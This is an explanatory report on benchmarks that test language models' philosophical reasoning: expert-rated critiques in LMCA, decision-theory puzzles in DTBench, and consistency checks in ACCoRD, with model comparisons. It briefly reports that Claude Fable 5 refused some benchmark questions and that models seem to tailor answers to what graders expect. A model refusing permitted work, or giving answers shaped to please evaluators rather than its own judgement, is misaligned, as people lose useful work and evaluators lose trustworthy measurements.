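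Ilić and Gignac's data suggest that MMLU's philosophy questions mostly test knowledge. They combined these questions with ones on international law and business ethics into a single score, which they classed as a measure of knowledge. It correlated at 0.98 with a score for medical and health knowledge, and at 0.99 with one that mixed general facts, marketing and computer security. It correlated less strongly with five mathematics tests, at 0.55 to 0.84, or about 0.6 to 0.9 after correcting for measurement error. One would expect the close match with the health score if both depend mainly on how much a model has read and remembered.

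The philosophy results might follow a different pattern from the law and business results in the same combined score, but probably not a very different one. The combined score has a reliability of 0.97, which implies that its three parts correlate with one another at about 0.9.

The general scales have the same gap. They count philosophy as one kind of knowledge, alongside history, literature and psychology. The scales for logic and critical thinking cover part of what philosophers do, and the question set includes 470 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, which is about as close as these collections come to testing arguments. But each of those questions has one right answer, like the GRE's verbal questions, and getting full marks doesn't require judging whether an argument's premises are true.

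Adding one good philosophy test to such a collection would hardly change the headline figures. Suppose ten technical tests correlate at 0.8 with one another and a philosophy test correlates with none of them. The first component of all eleven tests would still account for 75% of the variance, even though its weight for philosophy would be zero. The philosophy test's own correlation with the technical tests, among models released at about the same time, would be the informative number.

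## Judging philosophical arguments

Philosophy tests are hard to mark because philosophers don't agree on the answers. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) avoids this problem by having AI models judge arguments instead of conclusions. Its dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains philosophical positions, critiques of them, and experts' ratings of how good each critique is. A model does well if its ratings resemble the experts'.

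### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. Philosophers have never settled whether it is true, but they can often agree about the objections to it. One objection is that our verdicts on cases like the runaway boxcar seem to depend on more than the consequences. Another is that the theory breaks down if the total amount of well-being is infinite. Cooper and colleagues note that the first objection is more central but the second is harder to dispute. The second is nearly irrelevant, however, if someone defends utilitarianism only for finite worlds.

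The positions come from books, blogs, magazines, student coursework and other sources, and cover ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and the risks of AI. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The experts rated the critiques without being shown who wrote them, and spent about 5 to 15 minutes on each short one.

The paper, dated September 2025 but not posted to arXiv until July 2026, describes a dataset of 951 critiques of 442 positions. By August 2026 Cooper and colleagues had expanded it to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. They also changed how they score models, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

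Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
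| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is true if either of them is, which gives Z a 75% chance. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3, because refuting X would lower the chance of Z by a third, from 75% to 50%. If the critique is only half convincing, its strength is 0.5, and the product of the two is about 1/6. This product measures how much the critique damages the position, and it is the starting point for the overall rating. Experts often can't tell whether a critique is a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one, but the product is about the same either way.

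A critique gets no credit for strength for saying that most philosophers disagree with the position. It also gets little or none for saying that a claim lacks support, unless the claim is obviously suspect. If a position has several plausible readings, the experts give most weight to the reading on which the critique does worst.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that facts alone can never imply what anyone ought to do. One position in the dataset claims to refute them with this argument:

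1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Both premises look like statements of fact, and the conclusion follows from them. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes and could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05.

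A better critique is that the second premise is partly a moral claim, although it doesn't look like one. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and some of them are about what people ought to do, then people ought to do those things. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, gave the weak critique 0.9. It assessed each dimension in turn and noted that the first premise describes a belief. But it then concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through what Aunt Dahlia believes, and rated the critique fully correct. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much.

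The mistake is surprising in a model that was very good at programming. Programmers constantly have to distinguish an instruction from text that quotes it, which is much like distinguishing a moral claim from a report that someone believes it. Opus 4 presumably could make this kind of distinction but didn't do so here. Cooper and colleagues found that models reasoned more thoroughly when the prompt included examples, and that this prevented some of these failures but not all.

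### How the error is calculated

The paper's main measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, compares how a model and a human expert order critiques of the same position. For each pair of critiques:

- if the model and the expert prefer the same critique, the error is 0;
- if they prefer different ones, the error is the difference between the expert's two ratings;
- if the model rates the two equally, the error is half that difference.

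The researchers average the errors over all pairs for each position, then over all positions. Mistakes about nearly equal critiques therefore add little to the average.

This example adds an invented third critique, of middling quality, to the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument. The model's ratings are also invented, except for the 0.9 that Opus 4 gave the weak critique.

| Critique | Expert's rating | Model's rating |
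|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Middling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weak | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The model correctly rates the strong critique above the middling one, so that pair has an error of 0. It wrongly rates the weak critique above the strong one, with an error of 1.0, and above the middling one, with an error of 0.4. The average error is 1.4 / 3, or about 0.47. Rating all three the same would give 0.33, as would random guessing on average. Getting every pair wrong would give 0.67.

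On the real dataset, random guessing had an error of 0.173, about half the worst possible error of 0.35. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model in the paper, had an error of 0.080, or about 23% of the worst possible.

### Which models judge best

Newer and larger models generally judged critiques better. GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4.1, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.158 for GPT-3.5. Claude Opus 4 had an error of 0.099, down from 0.148 for its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus. The smallest models, such as GPT-4.1 nano at 0.173, did no better than chance. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the ranking matches general impressions of the models' ability, as well as several public leaderboards. This is the best evidence so far for the ranking claim, because the test uses philosophical arguments and has no simple answer key.

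Some of the exceptions involve models that were especially good at mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025, had an error of 0.104, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model with no thinking mode and much weaker mathematics, had an error of 0.103. GPT-5 nano was far better at competition mathematics than a January 2024 version of GPT-4, but both had an error of 0.152.

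GPT-5 nano's result depends on the measure, though. On the paper's second measure, which is how far a model's ratings are from the expert's on most of the dimensions, GPT-5 nano beats GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Opus. But a model can do badly on that measure just by rating every critique too highly, so the ranking error is a better measure of whether it can tell good arguments from bad.

### A comparison with mathematics

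The table below compares Cooper and colleagues' results for ten models with the same models' scores on the 2025 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition. Cooper and colleagues did not make this comparison themselves. All ten models are from 2025 and used a thinking mode. The developers announced the AIME scores.

| Model | AIME 2025 (% correct) | Mathematics rank | LMCA error | LMCA rank |
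|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 1 | 0.080 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 92.7 | 2 | 0.104 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.1 | 3 | 0.103 | 5 |
| o3 | 88.9 | 4 | 0.094 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0 | 5 | 0.115 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.2 | 6 | 0.152 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78.0 | 7 | 0.086 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 75.5 | 8 | 0.094 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.0 | 9 | 0.118 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.5 | 10 | 0.112 | 7 |

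The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 99.5, so the correlation is 1 − 597/990, or 0.40. We calculated this figure ourselves, and it does not come from the paper. With the paper's second measure, the correlation is 0.37.

With only ten models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. Many of the LMCA errors are also too close together to rank the models reliably, which tends to weaken the correlation. The comparison rules out a nearly perfect match between the two rankings, but it can't distinguish a fairly strong relationship from none.

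The relationship looks much closer if we include older models. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, the January 2024 version of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were all far worse at mathematics than the ten models in the table. Adding them raises the rank correlation to about 0.7, regardless of how the four rank against each other in mathematics. Most of that increase comes from the gap between old and new models.

Much of the disagreement between the mathematics and LMCA rankings in the table comes from comparing models from different companies. The three Claude models rank in the same order on both, as do the two Gemini models. But the Claude models judged arguments much better than their mathematics scores would suggest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them worse. Epoch AI's general capability index shows a similar mismatch. It gives Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini nearly equal scores (143.8, 144.0 and 144.2),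 yet Opus 4.1 had the lowest LMCA error of the three. How each company trains its models may affect their philosophical reasoning in ways that technical scores don't measure.

### Thinking mode barely helps

The paper's second main finding is that thinking mode made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs, each consisting of a model with thinking and the same or a closely related model without it. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

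| Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.086 ± 0.018 | 0.090 ± 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.094 ± 0.018 | 0.099 ± 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.112 ± 0.021 | 0.098 ± 0.016 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 ± 0.019 | 0.111 ± 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 ± 0.018 | 0.112 ± 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.135 ± 0.021 | 0.146 ± 0.022 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.138 ± 0.020 | 0.139 ± 0.022 |
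| Mistral Medium | 0.141 ± 0.022 | 0.145 ± 0.022 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.149 ± 0.021 | 0.142 ± 0.017 |
| Mistral Small | 0.150 ± 0.020 | 0.165 ± 0.024 |

Thinking helped in six pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one. In mathematics, by contrast, Anthropic reports that extended thinking raised Opus 4's score on the 2025 AIME from 34% to 76%.

Cooper and colleagues had expected longer reasoning to help. Their best guess is that developers train models' reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that this training doesn't generalize to conceptual questions. If they are right, the result is evidence against the transfer claim, but other explanations are possible.

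One possible explanation is noise. In every pair, the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so any single comparison could hide a real benefit. Across all ten pairs, thinking reduced the error by an average of 0.001, and the differences between pairs suggest a true average effect somewhere between an increase of about 0.005 and a reduction of about 0.008. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is 0.047. Noise could therefore hide a small benefit, but probably not a large one. The pooled range is somewhat too narrow because all ten pairs were tested on the same critiques, so any quirk of those critiques would affect every pair.

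Another explanation is that both versions could reason in writing. The prompt told every model to think step by step before giving its rating, as Opus 4 did at length for the Aunt Dahlia critique. The comparison is therefore between trained thinking and ordinary written reasoning. If a few paragraphs are enough to judge a short critique, longer thinking will add little, however good the training was.

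The pairs also differ in how well they test the effect of training. Six of them, the Claude and Gemini pairs, compare a single model with thinking switched on and off. If training on mathematics improved that model's judgement equally in both settings, the comparison would not reveal it. In the other four pairs, the developers released separate thinking and ordinary versions, which also differ in training. The thinking versions' error was 0.003 lower on average. This is better evidence for the researchers' guess, but the models in all four pairs are fairly weak judges, and the developers may have given the ordinary versions some of the same training.

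The guess is plausible because mistakes in mathematics often become apparent. A model that makes an error in a competition problem may run into a contradiction, or get a different answer when it tries a second method. But when Opus 4 misread Aunt Dahlia's first premise, its reasoning stayed consistent with the misreading, so a habit of checking for inconsistencies might not have helped.

### Judging without written reasoning

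A small experiment from 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, tested what happens when models give a rating without writing any reasoning first.

| Model | Error without written reasoning | Error with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |

Written reasoning reduced the error by 8% for Qwen and 23% for Opus, compared with answering at once. The 2025 experiment instead compared thinking mode with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Both results could be true if some reasoning helps and extra thinking adds little.

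The 2026 experiment also provides no evidence about the transfer claim, since the same trained model produced both sets of ratings. The sizes of the gains are uncertain too, because the experimenters gave no confidence intervals and averaged different numbers of attempts. They averaged three ratings per critique when the models reasoned in writing. When the models didn't, the experimenters averaged eight ratings from Opus, but for Qwen they used the probabilities it gave to each possible rating.

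Opus 4.8's error of 0.0501 is well below GPT-5's 0.080. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different prompts and averaging methods, but the difference is large enough to suggest real progress.

### The newer scores and the ceiling

The August 2026 version uses a simpler score. According to Epoch AI, which also publishes the results, it is the ordinary correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that matched the experts perfectly would score 100, and one that guessed at random would score about 0.

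Even an ideal judge wouldn't reach 100, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. Cooper and colleagues estimate the ceiling at about 85, based on how closely the experts agree with one another. In August 2026 the best models were still well below it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, on a broader index in which LMCA has a weight of 60%. Reaching that total requires at least 56 on LMCA, even with a perfect score on the rest of the index. Extrapolating from the trend, the researchers loosely expect scores to start approaching the ceiling around August 2027.

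That trend is a reason not to read too much into the result on thinking mode. Scores on the broader index have risen steadily since late 2024, the same period in which developers introduced reasoning models. The newer models are better at conceptual questions, possibly because they are larger, were trained on better data, or had reasoning training that also improved their answers with thinking switched off. The newer LMCA scores can't separate these causes, because the testers ran every model with the maximum thinking available.

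In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 was the best of the models at judging arguments but still fell short of expert level. On the 209 critiques that both Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on the paper's second measure, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other experts also came closer to Cooper than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 was also the best model at mathematics in the table above. Its gap from the experts is evidence against the expertise claim, at least for 2025.

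### Whether the ratings can be trusted

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the original 951 critiques and 1,445 of the later 1,461. If her views on philosophy are unusual, a model could lose points for disagreeing with her even when it has judged a critique well. To check this, the researchers had four to six people independently rate a set of about 50 critiques. The group then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements, with instructions to change a rating only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed.

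The raters resolved most of their large disagreements, bringing those ratings within 0.3 of each other. Usually one rater had read the position or critique differently, or wanted more detail before accepting that the critique refuted the position. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This supports the dataset's premise that judging an argument is easier than settling the question it addresses.

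Three disagreements remained large, including one about intuitions. The position in that case was that lack of money doesn't reduce a person's freedom, because only active interference by others can. The critique was that someone born without legs and someone whose legs the government removed at birth face the same limits on what they can do, so it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, and three other experts gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. A model that sided with the majority would have looked wrong if compared only with Cooper's ratings. The newer score uses the experts' average, but that makes no difference for critiques that only one person rated.

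All the raters also worked together on the project or knew its aims, and several have similar interests in decision theory and AI risk, so their agreement may partly reflect shared training and taste. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters could have produced different results. Philosophers from other traditions might care less about precise refutation and more about whether a critique offers a new way of seeing the problem, which earns only a little credit under the rubric.

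A model could also score well by preferring the researchers' writing style, without understanding any philosophy. In this dataset, critiques by language models are disproportionately weak, while long ones by the researchers are almost always strong.

The 2026 experiment suggests that at least one model made the opposite mistake. Among critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower, Qwen 3.6-27B gave 0.9 or more to 29% of those written by models but only 10% of those written by people. It may have rated fluent, confident writing as good reasoning. Its ratings hardly changed when the critiques were reworded, so they didn't depend on exact phrasing, but they could still have depended on features that survive rewording, such as length or organisation.

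The way the researchers chose critiques may also have made models look worse. They deliberately included some that their best AI judges disagreed about and others that those judges had rated highly, sometimes wrongly. This makes the test harder and more informative, but the dataset contains more critiques that models tend to misjudge than an ordinary collection of philosophical arguments would. The models that served as judges, and others with similar training, could be especially disadvantaged, which would distort comparisons between companies' models as well as comparisons between models and people.

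## Decision theory puzzles and consistent beliefs

Cooper and colleagues also built two tests that, unlike LMCA, don't depend on experts' ratings of arguments. DTBench contains questions about puzzles in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and most of them have a correct answer. ACCoRD checks whether a model's opinions on conceptual questions are consistent with one another. Both tests have a lot in common with mathematics, so if technical skill helps with any part of philosophy, it should help here.

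### Newcomb's problem

The puzzles in DTBench involve choices that are evidence about something they can't affect. The most famous is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take box B alone or take both. A predictor who is almost never wrong has already guessed your choice. If the predictor guessed that you would take only box B, they put the million in it. Otherwise they left it empty.

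Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 sets out the two standard recommendations. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If you take only box B, it almost certainly holds the million, and your expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both boxes, box B is almost certainly empty, and your expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only box B, or "one-boxing", and with these sums it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

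Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should take the action that will cause the best outcome. The predictor has already either put the million in box B or left it empty, and nothing you do now can change that. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Taking both is $1,000 better whatever q is, so under CDT you should take both boxes, which is called "two-boxing".

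Neither calculation contains a mistake, and people who understand both still disagree. One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do nearly always leave with a million dollars. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see into box B would want you to take both boxes, whatever it held. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, taking both boxes was the most popular answer among professional philosophers in a 2020 survey, at about 39%, while the general public splits about evenly.

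### Questions with and without a correct answer

DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test ability and have a correct answer, while the other 130 ask about attitudes and have no correct answer. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote nearly all of them, and Emery Cooper independently checked the ability questions. Epoch AI puts the score for random guessing at 40%.

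One puzzle from the attitude questions, known as XOR blackmail, shows the difference. An agent may be facing a scandal that would cost $150 million. A perfect predictor knows whether the scandal is real and sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of these is true:

- there is a scandal;
- the agent will pay on receiving the letter.

The letter has arrived. Paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

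The ability questions often name a theory and ask what it recommends. If the question here is what EDT recommends, the correct answer is to pay, because paying goes with the smaller loss. An agent who pays has learned that there is no scandal, since the letter would not have come if both statements were true, and loses $100 million. An agent who refuses has learned that there is a scandal and loses $150 million.

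In DTBench, the question is whether the agent should pay. CDT recommends refusing, since payment can't prevent the scandal. A third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), also recommends refusing. It treats a decision as the output of a procedure that the predictor can also work through, and recommends the output that would give the best results. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, an agent disposed to pay will get the letter whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.99 × $100 million + 0.01 × $150 million, or $100.5 million. The expected loss for an agent disposed to refuse is only 0.01 × $150 million, or $1.5 million. A defender of EDT can answer that the letter has already arrived, so it doesn't matter what disposition would have been good last week. DTBench records which theories a model's answer agrees with and doesn't mark it right or wrong.

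Some attitude questions are poor measures even of attitudes. Someone who works on the benchmark gave an example in a reply to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's earlier models. An AI assistant notices that its user's program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT. Must the assistant warn the user? Answering "no" counts as agreeing with CDT, but someone who thinks CDT is wrong could also answer "no" because they don't think it's worth a warning.

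### Whether 98% shows philosophical skill

Oesterheld and colleagues published the first version of this dataset in 2024, when models still differed enough in ability to compare strong ones with weak ones. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on the ability questions. By August Claude Fable 5 was answering 98% of them correctly, missing about eight of 407, so researchers can no longer use the test to tell the best models apart.

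This arguably counts as philosophical skill, since working out what a theory implies is a large part of what philosophers do. XOR blackmail is easy to get wrong because the reader has to distinguish what the agent causes, what the agent learns and what the predictor already knows, from a story in ordinary English. Claude Opus 4 failed to make a simpler distinction of this sort in the case of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. Memorization is also unlikely to explain the whole score, since most of the questions were new when Oesterheld wrote them.

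Once a puzzle's story and the decision theory are fixed, the answer follows from them, much as a theorem follows from axioms. Anthropic found that its recent models answered more of DTBench's ability questions correctly when allowed to reason for longer, as one would expect in mathematics, though the newest models have little room left to improve. Thinking mode made hardly any difference to how well models judged arguments on LMCA.

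A student who could state exactly what CDT, EDT and FDT recommend in every case would get full marks on DTBench, but might have nothing useful to say about which theory is right. Judging between the theories requires deciding how much it matters that one-boxers end up rich, or whether a good disposition can justify an act that does no good, and DTBench doesn't score those judgments. A result of 98% is good evidence that technical strength extends to the most formal part of philosophy, where Strohmaier and others expected AI to do well first, but weak evidence about the rest.

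### Abler models and the case against causal decision theory

More surprisingly, models' ability correlates with their answers to the attitude questions. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* recounts that in the 2024 data, models that were better at decision theory or scored higher on general tests were more likely to one-box. Anthropic found the same link between ability and agreement with EDT in its own recent models. In newer results covering many companies, the correlation between DTBench ability and favoring other answers over CDT's is about 0.8. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

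A model that agrees with EDT may be following FDT, because the two theories give the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 cases in which Claude Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it followed FDT in 10. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT all 100 times when asked openly which theory is correct.

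If a better understanding of decision theory leads models to reject CDT, that would be a striking case of skill on checkable questions carrying over to an uncheckable one. Carl Shulman's proposal relies on something like this. A more mundane explanation is that all models lean towards EDT to the same degree, and more capable models are better at working out which answer EDT favours. The dataset's creators tested this by grouping ability and attitude questions about the same scenario. A model's general ability still helped to predict its attitude after they controlled for how well it understood that scenario, so the mundane explanation can't be the full explanation.

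Other explanations remain possible. Among Anthropic's main models, preference against CDT also correlates with release date at 0.97, so anything that changed steadily over time could be responsible. One candidate is the training text. FDT is popular on LessWrong, an online forum with a lot of writing about decision theory, and companies may also train on text written by other companies' models. Models also sometimes seem to tailor their answers to what is expected. In its reasoning about XOR blackmail, Mythos 5 named the problem's source paper and then stated "the expected answer". In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes with the default prompt, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

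A small variation on Newcomb's problem suggests that some models hold their position with little regard for the theory behind it. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that seven leading models from early 2026 all one-boxed when asked for their personal answers. The author then cut the million dollars in box B to $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking only box B is now worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. Even EDT recommends two-boxing here unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek's model did this calculation and switched to two-boxing. Grok 4 got the same figures but still one-boxed. The author takes this as a sign that Grok was reasoning from principle, but it could equally have been repeating a familiar answer that its own arithmetic no longer supported.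 One or two conversations per model are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Training can also change these attitudes without giving a model any new argument. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. EDT recommends cooperating because a copy will probably make the same choice, while CDT recommends defecting because one copy's choice has no effect on the other's.

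The experimenters ran 16 attempts at a time, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If 12 attempts cooperate and 4 defect, a cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 24/15, or 1.6. Training therefore makes defection more common, until every attempt defects and scores 0.

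After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The experimenters designed the game to produce the effect with few resources, and they don't know how large it would be in companies' actual training. Still, training on a numerically scored task changed Kimi's opinion on an abstract philosophical question, and nothing suggests that Kimi became a better judge of the arguments for CDT. The agreement among the most capable models could have a similar cause.

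### Checking beliefs against one another

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) checks whether the related probabilities or preferences that separate copies of a model give could all belong to one consistent set of views, so it needs no answer key. The copies can't see each other's replies, so the model can't simply make its second answer fit its first.

Let A be the claim that insects can suffer, and B the claim that farming them is wrong. Suppose one copy of a model gives A a probability of 0.60, and another gives "A and B" a probability of 0.65. A can be true either with B or without B, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). Probabilities can't be negative, so P(A) must be at least as large as P(A and B). The model's two answers break this rule, because they imply that P(A and not B) is −0.05.

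The mistake would cost the model money if it bet on its beliefs. Someone could sell it a ticket for 65 cents that pays $1 if A and B are both true, and buy a ticket from it for 60 cents that pays $1 if A is true. The model is sure to lose at least 5 cents, because whenever it collects $1 on the ticket it bought, it owes $1 on the ticket it sold. It loses another dollar if insects can suffer and farming them is permissible.

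Preferences can be inconsistent as well, if they go round in a circle as majority voting did with the three voters.

Language models generated almost 14,000 such constraints of 18 types for ACCoRD, and an automated process filtered them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards a model's score. A score of 100 means perfect consistency, and in August 2026 the best models were still well short of it. Scoring doesn't require anyone to settle questions such as whether insects suffer, so ACCoRD avoids the need for an answer key more completely than LMCA does.

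Consistency checks can detect only some errors. If two probabilities are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, so a reasoner who made no errors would pass every check. But a reasoner can also pass while reasoning badly, because thoroughly wrong views can be consistent, as Bentham's Bulldog pointed out. A model might also fix an inconsistency by giving up the better of two beliefs.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured consistency and accuracy separately. He gave seven models short sets of records, such as a news source's past reports, and asked for several probabilities in separate conversations. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that the source is careful, and a probability that the source's latest claim is true of 90% if the source is careful and 40% if it isn't. Those answers imply a 75% chance that the claim is true (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4). If its direct answer is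 60%, the model is inconsistent.

The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, differed from its own commitments by only 1.5 percentage points on average, but its direct answers were much further from the truth. In log-odds, which Potash uses for both gaps and which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, its average inconsistency was 0.08 and its average error was 0.34. Inconsistency was still a useful warning sign, because in every model the less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62.

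On the simpler problems, all seven models were almost perfectly consistent when the records stated every number. They were less consistent on claims made up of several linked parts, especially when the evidence was described in words, such as "most sources are careful". With verbal evidence, average inconsistency on these linked claims reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Both models handled simpler verbal problems well, so the wording alone didn't explain the inconsistency. DeepSeek V4-Pro had lasting inconsistencies even on some problems that stated every number. None of the problems were philosophical, but philosophical arguments also tend to be chains of linked claims without numbers, so a model that calculates flawlessly may be much less reliable on them. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. The two most consistent models used about 400 to 500 tokens (word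 fragments) of reasoning per answer, and three less consistent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200.

### One index from three tests

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA, ACCoRD and the ability questions of DTBench into one score, on which random guessing gets 0. LMCA is the only one of the three with a ceiling well below 100.

| Test | Weight | Estimated ceiling | Most it can add to the index |
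|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | 85 | 51 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| DTBench | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Index | 100% | | 91 |

Claude Opus 5 led the index in August 2026 with a score of 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1), 17 points below the ceiling. If it did about as well on DTBench as Fable 5, very little of that gap can be due to DTBench. Fable 5 scored 98% there, or about 97% on a scale where guessing counts as 0, which would add 19.4 points to the index. Opus 5's other 54.2 points would have to come from LMCA and ACCoRD, which together can add at most 71. On that assumption, Opus 5 got 97% of the available points on DTBench, the test closest to mathematics, and 76% on the other two.

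Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. The trend follows each company's most capable model at the time of release, so it supports the ranking claim in the loose sense that systems which are better overall also do better on this index. Some of the rise must come from progress on DTBench, which can account for at most 20 points. Because DTBench scores are almost at their ceiling, nearly all further gains will have to come from judging arguments better and being more consistent. The scores date from August 10, so they don't cover GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in September and November.

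Within companies, scores on the index track general ability less closely. Cooper and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many outside tests, but each scored lower on the index than another model from the same company. This suggests that general ability alone doesn't determine a model's score.

The Anthropic case is the most doubtful of the three. Fable 5 refused to answer some questions, and the testers used Opus 5's answers in their place. This can't have caused Fable 5 to fall behind Opus 5, since the two models tie on those questions, but Fable 5 might have done better than Opus 5 on them if it had answered. It is also unclear which model was stronger in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's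 Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 came first on a widely used index of nine tests and beat Fable 5 on several benchmarks. By that ranking, the model that did better here was also the stronger one in general, so there is no mismatch to explain.

Gemini 3.6 Flash is a more interesting exception, because Google uses the name Flash for its smaller, cheaper models. OpenAI's small model o4-mini showed a similar pattern in 2025, ranking higher in mathematics than on LMCA. Intensive training on verifiable tasks may raise a small model's technical scores more than its conceptual ones. Two cases don't establish that, and small differences between models on the index could also be due to chance.

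## Moral reasoning

On the Conceptual Reasoning Index, models that are stronger overall mostly score higher. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of moral reasoning, seems to contradict this. It graded 14 models on how they reason about moral dilemmas and found little relationship between those grades and the models' scores in mathematics, coding and science. If that result is right, the ranking claim fails for a large part of philosophy.

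### How MoReBench grades reasoning

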